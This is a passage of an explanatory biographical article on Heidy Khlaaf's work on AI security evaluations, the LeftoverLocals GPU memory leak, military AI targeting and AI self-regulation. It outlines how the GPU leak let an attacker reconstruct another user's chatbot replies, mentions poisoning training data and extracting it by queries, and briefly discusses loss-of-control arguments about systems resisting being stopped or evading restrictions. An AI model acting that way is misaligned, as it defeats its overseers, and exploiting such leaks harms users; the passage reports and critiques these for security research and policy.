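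On national security, Brown and Khlaaf warned that language models could make convincing phishing messages cheaper to write. They were more worried that specialised models might help unskilled attackers exploit known flaws before victims installed the fixes. They asked the government to fund systematic ways of measuring what models can do. Such measurement had been the first step in the Codex assessment. They also wrote that language models were poorly suited to finding new vulnerabilities and did no better than guessing on programs that were not publicly available and discussed online. That judgement is out of date, because by 2026 such models were finding software flaws in large numbers.

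Trail of Bits sells audits, so it had a commercial interest in recommending independent ones. But the recommendation matches long-standing practice in the nuclear industry and other safety-critical fields.

### Cyber evaluations for the UK government

In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a research team inside the British government, announced that Trail of Bits would help it study the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI, with Khlaaf leading the work. That November, the government launched the AI Safety Institute as the taskforce's next stage at an international summit on AI safety. According to her AI Now Institute biography, Khlaaf led the cyber evaluations for the launch, which fits the government's announcement.

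According to the company's slides, the work had two parts. One was a framework for evaluating whether language models could help people carry out cyberattacks, with a preliminary evaluation of several foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses). The other was a study of how such models might introduce threats into the chain of suppliers and components organisations use to build software.

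The institute published a short summary of the first part in February 2024. Experts at Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into stages and the stages into tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or getting stolen data out of a network. They compared the models with experts on each task and scored the models' performance. The conclusion was that there might be a limited number of tasks in which the models of the time could make a novice more capable or faster.

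The summary omits the scores and the models' names. The scores were based on expert judgement, and the researchers did not compare them with how people perform without a model, which would show how much help a novice gets. The one example is a convincing fake persona for a simulated social network, which has more to do with disinformation than with breaking into computers. The AI Safety Institute cautioned that its summit demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and were not robust evaluation research. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had also ruled out using the institute's evaluations to declare any system "safe", which is consistent with Khlaaf's view of what such tests can establish.

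### LeftoverLocals

The practice's best-known finding was a flaw in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation for AI models. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) described the flaw. Tyler Sorensen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who also worked for the practice, discovered it in the summer of 2023. Khlaaf directed the practice and co-wrote the paper. Her AI Now biography says that she "unveiled" the vulnerability, which fairly describes the announcement but not the discovery.

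A GPU has a small, fast local memory where a program keeps numbers it needs repeatedly. Some GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left behind, even if the programs belonged to different users. To test for the flaw, the team wrote one program that filled the memory with a known number and another that looked for it. They tested 11 devices from seven makers and found leaks on those from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google also found leaks on some chips from Imagination.

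On a large AMD graphics card, an attacker could read about 5.5 MB each time the spying program ran, which is the card's entire local memory (84 units of 64 KB each). For one query to a language model with seven billion parameters, the leak totaled about 181 MB.

This was enough to follow someone else's chatbot session. An attacker could use the leaked fragments to identify which public model the victim was using and download a copy. The attacker then needed only the inputs to the model's last layer, about 4 KB at a time, to repeat the final calculation and recover the reply. The stolen text had some missing, repeated or wrong words but was easy to understand.

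The attack worked only if the spying program ran on the same machine at the same time as the chatbot, and the team found no way to run it from a website. Cloud companies were also unlikely to let several customers share a GPU in a way that exposed them to the attack. For the demonstration, the researchers replaced one calculation routine in the chatbot software with a more standard version of their own. They believed that the original was vulnerable too, but that attacking it would take more complicated mathematics.

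Trail of Bits reported the flaw on 8 September 2023 to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and manufacturers deal with vulnerabilities before they become public. The plan was to publish in December, but some makers asked for more time. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the public announcement, followed on 16 January and gave the state of the repairs:

| Maker | Position on 16 January 2024 |
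|---|---|
| Apple | Fixes in A17 and M3 chips; an M2 MacBook Air still appeared vulnerable on 10 January |
| AMD | Devices still vulnerable; the company was looking into remedies |
| Qualcomm | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Fix in a software release of December 2023 |

NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were unaffected, and the team saw no leak on the Intel hardware it tested. To fix the leak fully, the GPU must clear its local memory before any other program can start. One open-source driver for AMD chips already cleared the memory, but as a separate job, so a spying program could run before that job.

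The announcement also challenged the idea that open models are safe because anyone can inspect them. These models still depend on chips and drivers that outsiders often cannot examine. In this case, openness also helped the attacker, who could download the weights that were too large to steal.

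## Chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, and honours

Khlaaf joined AI Now between early 2024, when she was still at Trail of Bits, and October 2024, when a paper listed it as her affiliation. Her main subject there has been the military use of AI.

AI Now was founded in 2017 and became an independent non-profit in mid-2022. It says that foundations fund it, that it takes no money from companies, and that its funders do not influence its findings. It therefore lacks the commercial interest that Trail of Bits had in recommending audits. It does have the political aim of turning policy away from commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in a few technology companies. Khlaaf's output suggests that her post combines research with public comment on the technical claims of AI companies and armed forces.

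AI Now also published *Fission for Algorithms*, a report on nuclear regulation, in November 2025. The institute lists it alongside press coverage of Khlaaf, but the list doesn't include authors, so it doesn't show whether she wrote the report.

### Personal data and military targeting

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that the debate about AI and national security had focused on the wrong danger. Myers West is co-executive director of AI Now. Whittaker is its chief advisor, though the paper lists her affiliation as Signal, the messaging service. Policymakers were worried that foundation models might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, so a 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold that almost no model then reached. Meanwhile, armed forces were already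 using AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

Khlaaf and her co-authors argue that a widely available foundation model could give an adversary the means to watch and target the people whose personal information is in its training data. Companies copy some of this information from the web and buy some from data brokers. Details of who people are, whom they know and where they go help to sell advertisements, but they also help an army choose targets. Developers cannot reliably stop a model from revealing what it has learned, because attackers can recover training data just by sending queries. Limits on computing power would not prevent an adversary from using a model in this way.

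Their main precedent is Israel's use in Gaza of Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems that relied on personal information to support targeting. They acknowledge that none of these is a foundation model. Their evidence on foundation models is largely sales pitches and proposals, including a suggestion that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions. That example does little to support a claim about personal data. They show that models can leak personal data, but not that anyone has used leaks from a commercial model to build a target list.

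The argument about security is stronger. Military engineers need traceability, a record of where every part of a system came from. Nobody can produce one for a model trained on billions of web pages and corrected by workers unknown to the buyer. An attacker can plant harmful examples on websites that developers are likely to copy, or a worker who rates the model's answers can deliberately rate them badly. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore suggest that armed forces may have to keep their models separate from commercial ones. They add that a purely military model could still be inaccurate and leak its data.

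The paper also refines Khlaaf's earlier case against a general AI licence. She and her co-authors say that AI is distinctive because of what it learns, so controls should apply to the data. They propose traceability rules for military AI and limits on personal data in training. They also want restrictions on selling personal data abroad to extend to models trained on it.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

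In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) ask who should set the risk thresholds for military AI. They start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the mathematical analysis of risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, but his design target was one death a year per 100 million.

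Starr held that such numbers depend on values as well as science. An accident that disables one person for a year and one that disables 365 people for a day each both cause 365 days of disability, but someone who cares about the burden on each individual will think the first is worse. Starr thought that democracies consider both the total and the individual burden, while autocracies and armies give too much weight to the collective. He argued that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and society's representatives should decide what is acceptable.

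Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of both setting safety targets and arguing that their own systems meet them. They call the method "safety revisionism", meaning the redefinition of engineering terms that Khlaaf had criticised in 2023. For example, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a robustness target based on a safety case. In the tradition Khlaaf learned at Adelard, a safety case argues that a system meets a target that has already been set. If the developer derives the target from its own case, there is no outside standard for judging whether the target is too lax. Companies also promise that their models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but they do not define a catastrophe or give a probability, so an assessor has nothing to check.

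Khlaaf and Myers West dispute the usual defence of looser standards, that the United States must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China. They reply that Starr developed his thresholds during a nuclear arms race, and that unreliable systems with new security holes would weaken the country that fields them. They also describe an Israeli algorithm that estimated how many civilians were near a target from the number of phones connected to nearby cell towers. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none. A field trial that compared the estimates with real head counts could reveal such an error, which a general test of a model's abilities could miss.

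Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data cited by Military Times from a 2024 Bloomberg report. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The weakest safety integrity level allows a system to fail on at most 10% of demands, and Maven's error rate of about 40% was four times that threshold. The comparison is rough, since misidentifying an object does not always lead to a strike.

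Human analysts also fail by the same measure. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as the benchmark because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That makes sense for a reactor protection system, which does a job no person could do, but it is less convincing for targeting, where a commander can choose between a machine's judgement and an analyst's. On the published figures, though, Maven also performs worse than human analysts.

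Khlaaf and Myers West do not propose a threshold in the paper but want public bodies to set one, which they admit could take decades. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 does include numerical thresholds, according to a Politico account quoted by Merchant (2026) in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. Under the bill, the government could block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so mistaken military targeting would not count. Merchant, AI Now's journalist-in-residence, calls the bill self-serving. Congress would still have to pass it, however, and California's legislature has already adopted similar language.

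### How errors pass along a kill chain

A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. In July 2026 AI Now and Airwars, an organisation that investigates civilian harm in war, published *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account of AI's role in each step. It follows a fictional man called Christo through a simplified six-stage chain, with notes on the technology. The project's makers say that advanced militaries use the kinds of AI it shows.

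| What happens to Christo | AI involved | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks visit a disused community centre | Software that spots changes in satellite images | Ordinary activity can look like a threat |
| His phone enters the area and sends a text | Translation by a language model | The model can miss dialect or context |
| He receives a risk score of 7 out of 10 | A model that combines calls, social media and camera data | It can class civilians as fighters |
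| Cameras record him near an army base | Software that tracks faces and movement | Civilians may use the same roads as soldiers |
| Four people load crates into trucks | Object recognition on a drone | Unfamiliar settings and poor light cause mistakes |

The translated message contains the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency procedure. The analyst doesn't speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. With three minutes to review the evidence, the analyst skips part of it and confirms the score. Command sends a drone. After it films the loading, the analyst urgently recommends a strike.

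A scoring system can seem accurate and still produce many false alarms. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 200 of them fighters, a system that detects 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians would flag 180 fighters and 490 civilians. An analyst who trusts the list because the system correctly clears 95% of civilians would be wrong about nearly three quarters of the people on it.

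Errors can also accumulate. If five steps are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, all five are right only 59% of the time. A later step can catch an earlier mistake, but only if someone has the time and information to check. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an interview about the project, Khlaaf gave an example from an Associated Press investigation. A language model used by the Israeli army mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload", and people ended up on a target list. A human reviewer caught the error.

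Christo's story explains how mistakes can happen, but not how often. Evidence from real strikes is scarce, partly because armed forces do not always record what AI contributed. Airwars and The Independent investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US airstrike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior US official had said that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. Yet a spokesperson told the investigators that the military had "no way of knowing" whether AI had assisted that strike. This supports the demand for traceability in *Mind the Gap*. Khlaaf said it was still unclear whether AI had played any part in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

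In *Maven's dawn*, a later analysis of Maven's early years, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the programme reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017, and reported that harm increased after its introduction. The US military keeps secret how many strikes used Maven, so the analysis cannot establish that Maven caused the increase. Shabibi had also worked on the kill-chain project, so this is not fully independent confirmation. The findings still weaken the claim that AI had already made targeting safer for civilians.

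### Human oversight and the value of speed

Defence officials answer such criticism by pointing to human control. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He said the benefit is speed, since work that once took hours or days now takes seconds. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* similarly argues for investing in AI because modern war requires very fast decisions based on a growing volume of information. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times all said that a human operator makes the final decision to strike.

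Khlaaf doubts that having a human make the final decision is much of a safeguard, because people tend to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias. She argues that if an operator under pressure approves whatever the system suggests, a decision support system differs little in practice from an autonomous weapon.

The speeds armies aim for make this a serious objection. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, 20 soldiers using Maven in an exercise handled a targeting workload that had needed 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Planners then set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 soldiers shared those equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, less than half the time Christo's analyst had. An army that can handle such a workload with 20 people instead of 2,000 also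 has a real military advantage.

The AI Now Institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks* quotes Khlaaf calling speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting". In the Democracy Now! interview, she put the accuracy of these systems at 30 to 60%. That range matches older Pentagon data on how well Maven recognised objects. It does not apply to every military AI system or measure how many strikes hit civilians. The case for better testing is strong even without the claim that speed is a cover for indiscriminate targeting.

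Some legal scholars also consider "human in the loop" a poor test. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) urges the Pentagon to abandon it and ask instead how much control people keep over the whole process. In June 2026, more than 200 civil society groups and advocates went further and called for an immediate halt to AI in kill chains, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). Australia's published doctrine does not yet set a standard for a commander who acts on an AI recommendation, according to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum.

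*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, makes a different criticism, warning that the focus on targeting distracts from other military uses of AI, such as supply and maintenance. The US Defense Logistics Agency alone reports more than 200 uses. This complaint about a debate Khlaaf helped to start is similar to her own accusation that others concentrated too narrowly on weapons of mass destruction. Her method would separate systems that schedule repairs from those that select targets, since the possible harms differ.

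### Self-regulation and extinction

In September 2026 Khlaaf wrote an opinion article for Nature, *Why AI companies can't be trusted to self-regulate*. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, it argues that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as high-risk industries from aviation to banking do. Khlaaf also distrusts the companies' own accounts. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, she told NBC News that the company's blog post omitted many details needed to verify its claims.

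The companies have moved some way towards outside testing. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokers and can fine them, under the supervision of a government agency. An AI version would meet part of Khlaaf's demand if it had similar powers and supervision, but not if the companies controlled it.

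She is also sceptical of warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, which she called "fear-mongering" in *Nature*. She is more worried about unreliable systems where lives depend on them. Some critics suspect that companies use talk of extinction as advertising, but Karpf (2026) argues in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the insiders who issue these warnings sincerely believe them. Karpf adds that their sincerity is no reason for anyone else to believe the warnings.

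Researchers who fear a loss of control argue that a very capable system could pursue a badly specified goal and resist attempts to stop it. They add that a disaster would prove the point too late. Khlaaf answers that claims about AI must be open to disproof. Testing them need not mean waiting for a disaster. Nuclear engineers estimated the risk of meltdowns by breaking them into smaller failures they could study, and researchers can likewise test whether models evade restrictions or hide what they are doing. Such tests could support or weaken parts of the argument, though they would not by themselves yield a probability of extinction.

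The two sides also interpret the incidents of 2026 differently. After the breach that AI Now calls "the OpenAI hack", which reached data at the AI company Hugging Face, Khlaaf said that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped it much earlier. She told Democracy Now! that AI systems do what people build them to do, and that talk of "rogue" agents shifts blame away from their makers. But she also said that developers may specify tasks imprecisely. Researchers concerned about loss of control worry about that too, and their argument does not require a machine to have a will. Her explanation is a good reason to hold companies responsible, but it does not show that more capable systems will stay controllable, and the incidents do not show that such systems threaten human survival.

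### Honours and appointments

Khlaaf's biography at the AI Now Institute lists two honours from 2025. TIME named her among its 100 most influential people in AI, and MIT Technology Review included her in its 35 Innovators Under 35.

It also lists three appointments, without dates. She is a member of SC 42, the committee that develops international AI standards under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). She belongs to the network of experts for the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which is not the same as having a seat on the body itself. She is also in a World Economic Forum working group on certification. All three appointments come from her employer's account, which does not describe what she contributed.
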